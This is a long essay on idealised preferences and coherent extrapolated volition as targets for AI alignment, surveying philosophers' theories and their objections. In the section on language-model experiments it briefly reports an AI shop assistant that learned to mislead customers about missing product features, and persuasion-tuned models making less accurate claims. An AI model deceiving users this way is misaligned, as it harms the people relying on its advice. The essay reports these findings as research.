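An AI that served people's idealised preferences might avoid the mistakes in their present wishes and the limits of what they can now imagine. Economists and philosophers first developed the idea of idealised preferences as an account of what is good for a person. Its best-known form in AI is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a superintelligent machine would do what people would agree on wanting if they were better informed.

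The case for idealising is strong when the correction is small and the person would accept it as soon as someone explained it. Supporters of CEV want to go much further and have an AI serve what people would want after learning everything and considering every argument. Their arguments strongly support not locking in today's values permanently, but give less support to any particular procedure for improving those values.

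### The perfectly informed adviser

Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. This definition requires a definite answer to what she would want in those conditions, but it doesn't require an inner rational agent.

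The philosopher Richard Brandt described how a person might come to have better-informed desires. In a 1979 passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he calls the method "cognitive psychotherapy", the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information". Suppose a dog bit a man when he was five, and he still refuses to visit friends who own spaniels. If he repeatedly and vividly called to mind how gentle these spaniels are, his aversion might fade, in which case Brandt would count it as irrational. If it survived, Brandt would count it as rational, even if the man's friends thought it silly. Nobody tells the man what he ought to want. His desires are subject only to what Brandt, in a phrase that Loeb (1995) quotes, called "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", and a cruel desire might survive that too.

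In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton calls the improved person A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon help with both his stomach and his homesickness. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Knowing all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so they are in Lonnie's interest even though Lonnie doesn't want them.

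The form of Railton's question matters because what an adviser wants for himself can be very different from what he wants for the person he advises. As Railton points out, A+ does not want more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want A to seek some. The same applies to self-control. The woman described earlier keeps no biscuits at home because she can't resist them. Her idealised self could keep a full tin and eat one a week, but would want the actual woman to leave the tin empty. An AI that copied the idealised self's preferences for her own life would stock the actual woman's home with biscuits.

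Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining something by what would be true under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the thing itself. According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton designed his formula to avoid it.

Railton also holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because the adviser recommends them. The adviser would recommend them because of those same facts. An AI could therefore notice that Lonnie is dehydrated without simulating an idealised version of him. Advising him on whether to emigrate would be harder, because the relevant facts would include how his desires would respond to each kind of life.

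Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and counts earlier versions by Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls among them. These theories concern a person's own good, and Railton warns that some people may be made in such a way that their good includes repulsive things. He would criticise such things as morally bad instead of denying that they benefit the person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's account can achieve all its aims. Philosophers have also raised wider objections to letting any idealised self speak for the actual one.

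David Lewis extended the approach from a person's good to value in general. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) defines a value as something we would be "disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes does not value them, however many he smokes. The ideal conditions, for Lewis, are those in which we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Someone deciding whether to have a child would have to imagine getting up at four every morning and hearing the child's first words, because statistics about parenthood would not be enough. Lewis first presented the theory at a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), where Michael Smith applied a similar analysis to moral rightness.

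### What CEV adds to a person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. He has to choose between two boxes and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after certain changes, of which Yudkowsky lists four.

| Yudkowsky's phrase | What changes | Example |
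|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | The person's beliefs become true and more complete | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B |
| "thought faster" | The person has more time and mental power | After another week's thought, someone drops an elaborate plan for reaching a banana and uses three ropes and a teddy bear |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Traits that the person would rather not have lose their influence | Fred's hatred no longer drives his decisions |
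| "had grown up farther together" | The person has gone on developing in the company of others | Fred's views come from years of life and argument with other people, not from a padded cell |

The third change is the most ambitious. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, this Fred is horrified by the plan, so the AI does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The AI takes its standard for improving Fred from his own wish to be a better person, so if he wished to be more ruthless, it might extrapolate a more ruthless Fred.

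A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists slightly different changes. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or the ability to modify themselves.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to measure how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, as with the boxes. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious to him. At a long distance, the present Fred would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should keep to short distances, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still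 disagrees, his friend should accept that. But Yudkowsky would not apply this rule to a genie, because a genie that followed it might warn Fred that his wish was fatal and then grant it when he insisted.

### How the AI would weigh agreement

The AI would act only on wishes that cohere, meaning that many extrapolated people share them and few strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a wish to count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes but not filling people's lives with them.

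Yudkowsky revised these rules before he finished the paper. He worried that if every large change needed a compromise, humanity might never escape the programmers' first attempt, so he moved the rules about agreement from the core of CEV to a list of things people might want later. He presents CEV as a starting point from which the AI would work out what program humanity would want it to run, which might be something entirely different.

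The AI should mostly leave a matter alone if people would disagree about it even when better informed. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. If people's futures depend on decisions they haven't yet made, it should keep the options open. If it finds hardly any agreement, it should stop safely rather than guess, since the programmers have probably defined "what people would want" badly. It is disputed whether humanity would agree about enough to guide an AI.

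The details of the weighing could matter enormously. Arbital mentions a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates for different views bargain as in a parliament, so that a minority can spend its influence on what it cares about most. In one version, if the delegates can't agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the danger. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that any other winner would create a heaven worth 1 unit to each ordinary person, and that hell would be worth −100. For an ordinary person, the value of letting the bargaining fail is

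0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than a future containing nothing. The majority would therefore give up almost everything in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random-dictator version. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

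This kind of extrapolation differs from turning people into Homo economicus. Even if a miser already obeyed every axiom of rational choice, under CEV the AI would still ask what he would want if he knew how his children lived and had thought about how he wished to be remembered. The AI can also help people whose preferences are inconsistent. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits her preferences, but it would be absurd for the AI to refuse to help her for that reason. It could give her whatever she would pick from all three, the topping she would enjoy most, or what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. It could also let her choose and only make sure that nobody had poisoned the pizza.

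### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

The instruction to extrapolate a person is vague. In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a similar target mathematically. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find the right one. Christiano's definition has roughly three steps.

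1. Take detailed data about a person and use them to define a mathematical model that would respond to any situation as she would.
2. Imagine this model in a virtual world with practically unlimited time and computing power. There she can think, do research, make copies of herself and consult simulated colleagues or even a whole simulated society.
3. When she is ready, she produces a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it turns out to be.

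The AI would have to estimate the outcome of this deliberation, but nobody would have to run it. The outcome is a definite but unknown fact, like a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Suppose an AI is considering a dam that would flood a valley full of monkeys, and the deliberator would score each possible future between 0 and 1. The AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would score the dam at 0.6, and a 40 per cent chance that she would come to care a lot about monkeys and score it at 0.1. It expects her to score the untouched valley at 0.5 either way. The dam's expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.40, so the AI leaves the valley alone even though it thinks she would probably favour the dam.

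Christiano's definition is more precise than CEV, but it gives great influence to whoever enters the virtual world. Yudkowsky wanted to model how people would develop together, while Christiano's deliberator starts alone and has to decide whose company to simulate. She must also end with a utility function, so the proposal treats Homo economicus as the result of reflection, not as a description of the person who starts it. Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

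### Do the reasons for idealising hold up?

People already defer to better-informed versions of themselves. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks a friend for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the fridge. The friend brings lemonade, guessing that the first person would want it if she knew. Railton observes that people who come to believe they wouldn't want something if they were fully informed usually feel that this is a reason not to pursue it.

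In these cases the person keeps her goal, a drink or a diamond, and changes her mind only about how to get it. Deferring about goals is different. Arbital also mentions a man who wants revenge on the Capulets but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. He might accept this later self's judgement if new facts had changed his mind, but not if he thought the talk had worn him down. Everyday deference therefore supports corrections that people would recognise as corrections, but gives little support to conclusions they would find incomprehensible.

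Supporters of CEV also appeal to moral progress. Yudkowsky recalls that black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory, and suggests that people may one day be equally appalled by something we consider normal, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. To do better, they would have needed a way to tell improvements in their values from other changes without already knowing which values were better. Arbital proposes counting a change as an improvement if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

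History is weaker evidence for this proposal than it looks. Slavery ended through revolts, wars and political struggle as well as argument, and enslaved people did not need centuries of reflection to oppose it. People also judge progress by the values that prevailed, so almost any history would look like progress to those living at its end. But the Greek example is still an argument against locking values in, because a Greek could see that he might be wrong about battle without knowing what his descendants would believe.

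Moral change also makes a faulty extrapolation hard to detect. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us. Horror at the AI's plans would therefore be poor evidence that it had made a mistake. He considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the extrapolated outcome. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also give one present-day person a veto over the future.

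The more powerful an AI is, the more damage it can do by serving a mistaken preference. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, see nothing obviously wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences if it can't significantly affect anyone else. A system that could shape humanity's whole future would magnify the effects of mistaken preferences, but it would magnify mistakes in the idealisation procedure just as much. According to Arbital, CEV is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence, and it would be better to start with an AI that carries out limited tasks. The power of such systems is therefore at least as good a reason to move slowly and keep decisions reversible as it is to idealise preferences.

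Dale and Saad examine another reason to distrust present values: evolution shaped them. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you have lost your justification for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, favouring values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

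Limited versions of the argument favour some idealisation. For instance, people may care less about animals or digital minds because their ancestors gained from cooperating within small groups. A person who learned this might decide, on reflection, that the bias was unjustified. An AI that served her unreflective preferences would still act on it. Dale and Saad also mention an attempt to debunk our attachment to retribution, the desire that Goetz's readers had called an error. But a rule against every evolved attitude would remove too much. Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to discount tribal loyalties might also discard the special importance of friends and family.

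The most ambitious version of the evolutionary argument would undermine idealising too. If evolution left all our values irreparably mistaken, people would rely on those same values when reflecting and have no reliable way to improve them. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad say the standing of all these arguments is extremely controversial, but point out that even an unsound argument could affect how confident people are in their values.

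It also matters whether there are moral truths that evolution could have led us to miss. On Lewis's theory, what is valuable depends on what we would value in ideal conditions. He admits that this comes "too close for comfort" to making different things valuable for differently disposed people. On such a theory, evolution matters mainly through how people would react to learning about it. In an example from Dale and Saad, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If full information about the belief's evolutionary origins would lead her to abandon it, then on a theory like Lewis's the belief was mistaken by her own standards. An AI serving actual preferences could sometimes reach the same result, because many people already want it to take the best evidence into account.

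### Trying parts of the procedure with language models

Researchers have begun to test some of the simpler corrections, such as telling people how their choices would turn out. In one experiment in *RLHS* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025), an AI shop assistant advised customers about products. When the researchers trained it on ratings that customers gave before they could know the truth, it learned to mislead them about missing features. The researchers then had a language model simulate what would happen after the purchase, and collected ratings that took this information into account. An assistant trained on these ratings served customers better, both in simulations and in tests with human participants. This resembles opening the boxes for Fred before asking which one he wants. The correction is small, and the result can be checked independently, because the product either has the feature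 the customer needed or does not.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried something closer to moral growth in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and helped them state the values behind their answers. Participants then considered imaginary people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations, and 89 per cent of participants thought the result was fair. Participants judged moral growth themselves, whereas under CEV the AI would have to predict it.

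Such predictions are still difficult even without idealisation. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) used extensive data about individual Americans to build a "digital twin" of each one, a language model instructed to answer as that person would. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only about 0.2. Newer models may do better. Researchers can check a twin's answers by asking the person, but they have no such way to check a prediction of what that person would say after a thousand years of considering every argument.

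An AI that chose which arguments an extrapolated person would hear could change her mind a great deal without making her better informed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

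## Does an idealised self speak for the actual person?

Even if an AI could predict perfectly what a woman would want if she knew more, she could still ask why that should outweigh what she wants now. Philosophers have raised versions of this objection since the 1980s, mostly against theories like Railton's, in which a fully informed adviser determines what is good for someone. Few of their arguments count against correcting a simple factual mistake, but most limit how far a correction can go before the corrected person stops representing the actual one. If David Enoch's objection succeeds, however, anyone who thinks things are good for people because they desire them has no reason to correct those desires at all.

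### Can one mind know every life?

Railton's adviser has to know how each life open to a person would feel from the inside, such as life as a nun or as a mother of four. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no single mind could hold all this knowledge. If the adviser lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her memories of the earlier lives would change how the later ones felt. For example, if she remembered kisses from earlier lives, she could not experience the first kiss of a later life as someone who had never been kissed would.

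Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She can then experience the first kiss in each life as a first kiss. But she may have thought the nun's life best while she was a nun and the mother's life best while she was a mother, and her recovered memories do not show which judgement to trust.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati argues that some lives cannot be compared from a neutral standpoint. A person keeps the same tastes whether she chooses liquorice or peach ice cream, but if she chooses between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and one of resolute obtuseness, she is also choosing which feelings she will be capable of. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference.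 Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but not that one is impossible.

Sobel also suggested that the adviser might find the actual person's life so wretched by comparison that she would wish that person dead. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, since a system for comparing lives need not feel contempt. But the adviser's opinion is supposed to matter to the actual person because the adviser is that same person with more information. A designer who removes the adviser's human reactions to make her more reliable also weakens the actual person's reason for listening to her.

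A better reply is to require the adviser to know less. Norlin suggests that an adviser might know only what the person herself is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept a theory of that kind. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument depends on requiring that the adviser never make a mistake, a standard nobody applies to ordinary judgements. One reader of the summary imagined Alice, who spends a day with a good book, and Bob, who spends it under attack from angry baboons. The reader could easily say whose day was better without having lived either.

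Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013 that many idealised versions of a person might reach a verdict together, as a parliament does. If the versions who know convent life still disagree with those who know family life, an AI could treat the two lives as incommensurable and leave the choice to the woman.

Both replies require a decision that can change the result. Someone must choose which facts a partly informed adviser learns, or how several advisers vote. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are therefore a serious problem for theories that require full information, but they don't rule out an adviser who merely knows more than the actual person.

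### Correcting a watch and correcting a desire

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch criticised subjectivists, who believe that something is good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for it. He compared desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a dying battery, because the time does not depend on the watch and a weak battery can make the watch wrong. But if the watch fixed the time, so that it was three o'clock whenever the hands pointed to three, a new battery would not make it any more accurate. Enoch thinks subjectivists treat desires like this second watch, as fixing what is good for a person, yet correct them as if they could be inaccurate like the first.

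If subjectivists stop correcting desires, they get absurd results. A woman may badly want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. If her present desire determines what is good for her, the marriage is good for her. Subjectivists could instead justify correcting desires on the grounds that it gives more sensible results. Enoch calls this ad hoc, because it doesn't explain why an uninformed desire should count for less.

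Lewis had pointed out that people often try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replies that they do this because they implicitly believe in values that exist independently of desire, even if that belief is false. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise ordinary ideas about value is in a better position. This is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories in that spirit.

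Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers subjectivists a reason for correcting desires that is consistent with their own view. He describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time and vary the order, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the toothpaste she used that morning. They do not know which flavour should win, and only her liking a flavour best makes it her favourite.

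Sobel thinks information does the same for desires in general. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in one sense she does not want the marriage she would actually get. A desire that survives an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object. What the marriage would be like does not depend on her desires, and she can be wrong about it even if only her desires can make the marriage good for her.

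Enoch also argued that only a person's actual desires connect her with her own good, and that anything else would feel alien to her. Sobel answers that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't feel threatened by the desires they would form if they knew the town better. And some people do feel alienated from their actual desires.

The ice-cream test may prove less than Sobel wants. The taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy before the test began, so perhaps the test only told her how to get it. The philosopher Donald Hubin gives authority to what people already want for its own sake, and uses information to find out how to get it. In simple cases an AI would do the same thing on either view. For example, it would tell the woman what the marriage would be like. The views differ when information would give someone a new desire. Suppose a man who has no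 interest in birds would come to love them if he learned their songs. Sobel can count that possible love now, but Hubin can count it only if the man already wants something that birdsong would satisfy.

Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems to have the better argument about correcting facts, but his defence is narrow. It gives a subjectivist reason to show people their options accurately, but none to make them think a million times faster, remove the traits they dislike or make their preferences consistent. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot forecast accurately, and his own 1994 paper suggests that no single adviser could do so for every possible life. He notes that other subjectivists, including Lewis, asked for less than full information. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for example,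 wanted only that people have no false beliefs.

Enoch's objection does not apply to people who believe that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants. They can correct desires, as they would an ordinary watch, because either can be wrong. But they cannot treat the corrected desires as right by definition, because even a well-informed person can be mistaken about what is good.

### Who chooses the corrections?

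The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had leaned towards this idealising kind of subjectivism, but he came to doubt that an idealised self could be the final authority on anyone's values. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximises paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into it. An engineer could give Clippy any amount of knowledge and then check that the goal had not changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such written goal. An idealisation procedure would have to construct a person's values from a tangle of feelings, habits and principles, and nobody could check the result against the values she had all along.

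The difference between the actual and idealised person hardly matters when idealisation only corrects a factual mistake, like Fred's about which box held the diamond. But Harriet, one of Carlsmith's characters, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. Telling her more about the colleague may not resolve this conflict. Many idealisers would side with her wish to lose the desire, but Carlsmith asks why that wish should automatically win, since Harriet wants both things.

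A change that a person would approve of only afterwards is even harder to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. What her idealised self wants depends on whether that self has read the novel, and no further fact about the book settles whether reading it should be part of the idealisation.

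A designer could defer to the altruist's actual attitudes and leave out the novel because she distrusts it. But she may have no settled view about how her values should develop, or her view may change every week. She may also choose badly, for example by sincerely preferring a procedure that locks in her present beliefs before she learns anything that would disturb them. Deferring to her idealised attitudes instead is circular, because the designer needs a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. Asking whether the idealised person approves of the process that produced her doesn't help either. The egoist approves of the novel, and a captive brainwashed into maximising paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

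Any stopping point for idealisation also looks arbitrary. If a person's values are whatever ten copies of her would settle on after a thousand years of thought, it is hard to explain why a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would not be a better standard.

However, people often manage without a perfect procedure. A group that disagrees about which voting system is best cannot use the best system to decide, but its members can all reject a system under which everybody loses. Similarly, a woman can rule out brainwashing before she knows the best way to reflect. An AI could begin with corrections she would accept now, such as checking her facts, and ask her again before going further. The circularity is then harmless, but only because the idealised self gets its authority from the actual woman's consent. Carlsmith's argument is much more damaging to a procedure that is meant to bind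 her whether or not she accepts it.

### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose a woman is deciding how to divide her estate between her family and a charity that treats malaria abroad. At first she would give half to each. She then hears two arguments. One is that loving people involves putting them first, so a mother who counted her daughter as one person among billions would not really love her. The other is that a stranger's child suffers as much as her own, and that distance does not make anyone matter less.

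In this example, each argument moves her by 40 percentage points, or by only 10 if she already leans the other way. The table shows the percentage she would leave to her family, which cannot go above 100 or below 0.

| Argument she hears first | At the start | After one argument | After both | After hearing both again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Strangers | 50 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

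She comes to put her family first in one case and strangers' needs first in the other. She has heard the same two arguments in both cases, and neither contains a factual error. Repeating the arguments moves the two versions of her further apart.

If the arguments were evidence about a fact, a careful reasoner could keep their order from affecting her conclusion. Suppose she thinks rain is as likely as not, then notices two unrelated signs, one that multiplies the odds of rain by four and one that halves them. She ends with odds of two to one whichever she notices first, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4. A defender of idealisation might therefore call her resistance to the second argument about her estate a bias and remove it. Each argument would then move her by 40 points, and she would end at 50 in either order.

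But people can often reasonably judge a new argument by what they already believe. Once the woman believes that love requires putting particular people first, she may conclude from the argument about strangers that love has a downside, without concluding that she should love her family less. Whether she has misunderstood the argument or given it the right weight is partly a question about values.

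Training in moral argument does not seem to remove such effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read versions of a moral dilemma affected their judgements as much as it affected other academics'. Making them wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. The experiment tested quick judgements about single cases, so it cannot show where years of reflection would lead. But it is evidence against assuming that thoughtful people will reach the same conclusion whatever path their reflection takes.

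A person's possible idealised selves may still agree about a great deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising the amount of helium in the universe. If almost every version of a person rejects something, an AI has good reason to avoid it without deciding which version is authoritative. Averaging works less well when the versions disagree. The average of 80 and 20 is 50. The woman would have divided her estate that way before she heard either argument, but neither of the versions who heard both thinks it right.

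Some people think it rational to act as though all routes of idealisation converge. They reason that if the routes do converge, anyone who refuses to follow them misses out, and if they don't, every outcome is equally acceptable, so nothing is lost. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this reasoning works only for people whose values are still unsettled. A woman who is certain that she wants to provide for her family has something to lose if an AI happens to begin her idealisation with the argument about strangers.

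If a person would reach a conclusion only when she considers things in certain orders, that is a strong objection to acting on the conclusion, though not to idealising as such. An AI that could simulate her reflection could check for this by changing the order and seeing whether she reached the same conclusion.

### Leaving the decision to a better self

Carlsmith also worries that idealisation makes people passive. Suppose a woman resolves to do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. Her rule is now to do whatever she does, which does not help her decide. She could rely on her desires instead, since she may simply find that she wants something. But if her desires conflict, she still has to choose between them, and she cannot keep deferring to a still better-informed self forever. If an idealised self may eventually make that choice, it is not obvious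 why the actual woman may not.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject such a self. If a process of reflection would make him cruel, that is a fact about what the process would do to him, and he can respond by avoiding it.

Carlsmith treats idealised selves as possible advisers whom he may trust to different degrees. He readily trusts an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and observe anyone's life but is not much cleverer than he is. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost copying itself, building a civilisation and developing aims he cannot understand. On this view, an idealised self has no automatic authority, however good the procedure that produced it, but consulting one can still be wise.

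### When the person hears the reasons and refuses

Rosati thought that an idealised self might want things for a person that the person does not care about. For example, a tactless man's idealised self must be able to feel what his friends feel to understand how he hurts them. If the man himself lacks empathy, he may not care that this more sensitive version of him wants him to keep quiet. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

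In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting people's ideals among their present motives. If the tactless man wants to be a kinder friend, his adviser's wish appeals to something he already cares about. But this reply does not work for a man who has no such ideal.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion. The information makes the conversion reasonable but does not require it. The convert wants the actual man to convert too, but the man still thinks that would be unreasonable. Shemmer argues that an adviser may recommend only what it could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust, and that advice without such a justification is an imposition.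 He thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but that even this version conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

The part about trust allows for things a person cannot follow herself, such as how a drug works. But it doesn't protect her if the AI that recommends a correction also vouches for the reasons. Some person or system independent of the AI would have to be able to follow the reasons and reject them.

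A refusal after hearing the reasons can still be a mistake. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He is too terrified to do it, but would want himself to if he could think calmly. Denny knows that the 10,000 dollars he plans to spend on a grand piano would probably save several lives if he donated it, but he may not grasp what that means. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. An AI would have good reason to talk to Ernesto again when he was calmer, and to offer Denny a film about the people his money could help.

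If Denny watches the film, thinks about it for a week and still wants the piano, the AI can no longer blame his choice on a lack of information. The reason to consult an informed version of him was to learn what he would want once he had the facts. Now that he has the facts that matter, his own answer is better evidence than a prediction. The AI might still predict that another argument, or another century of thought, would change his mind, and it could tell him so. But that prediction is a weak reason to overrule him about his own money, since a further argument might change his mind back.

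Idealised preferences have more authority when nobody can ask the person. If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, her doctors and family have to work out what she would want if she knew about her condition and the available treatments. They may get it wrong, but she has not refused anything, and nobody available can give a better answer.

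## Does saving humanity mean preserving its present preferences?

Doctors who have to guess an unconscious patient's wishes usually do so for only a few days or weeks, and the patient may wake up and correct them. A very powerful AI might have to guess the wishes of everybody, including people not yet born, and perhaps nobody could correct it. Its designers would have to decide whether saving humanity means preserving its present preferences.

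Few writers on AI want to preserve humanity's present preferences exactly as they are. They disagree about what should be preserved instead, and this matters more if people would still want different things after long reflection. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values.

### Four things that might survive

"Saving humanity" could mean saving the people now alive, their present preferences, their capacity to change those preferences, or what they would value after idealisation. These usually go together, but any one of them could survive without the other three.

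| What survives | A world without the other three |
|---|---|
| Living people | An AI keeps everyone healthy but alters their brains, so that they want only to watch a lamp blink and can never want anything else |
| Present preferences | Today's people have died. Machines raise successors with exactly the tastes, loyalties and prejudices of 2026 and stop them from developing others |
| The capacity to change | Today's people have died. Their descendants argue freely about how to live, and after a thousand years have talked themselves into a cruelty that no idealised version of anyone now alive would accept |
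| Idealised values | Today's people have died. An AI has worked out what they would have valued after idealisation, and has built successors who value exactly that and cannot change their minds |

In the last of these worlds, the successors are Homo economicus. They never contradict themselves, and the AI gives them everything they want. Nobody alive today would recognise them as relatives, and they might see no point in a love song or a family quarrel. Someone who thinks that a person's idealised self is the final authority on that person's values could still call this world a success. But if the designers had aimed only to make the successors consistent, the successors might lack even those idealised values.

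The example of the people watching the lamp shows that survival is not enough, but survival also depends on problems that choosing the right values cannot solve. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that defining an AI's goal was "not the life-or-death problem on which the survival of humanity depends". Designers also had to find a way to give an AI any goal at all without it wiping out humanity.

### Human values as a starting point

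In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit a great deal from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. He imagined minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might want the feeling of having found a friend or made a discovery, without caring whether it had. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them. None of these minds would notice a mistake, because evolution happened to give humans a wish for novelty that reason does not require.

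Yudkowsky does not want to keep present values unchanged. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine and lives he could never understand. But he thinks that changing values for the better requires a standard to judge the change by, and that the standards he cares about exist only in human brains. On his view, such beings could be a triumph or a disaster, depending on how they came about.

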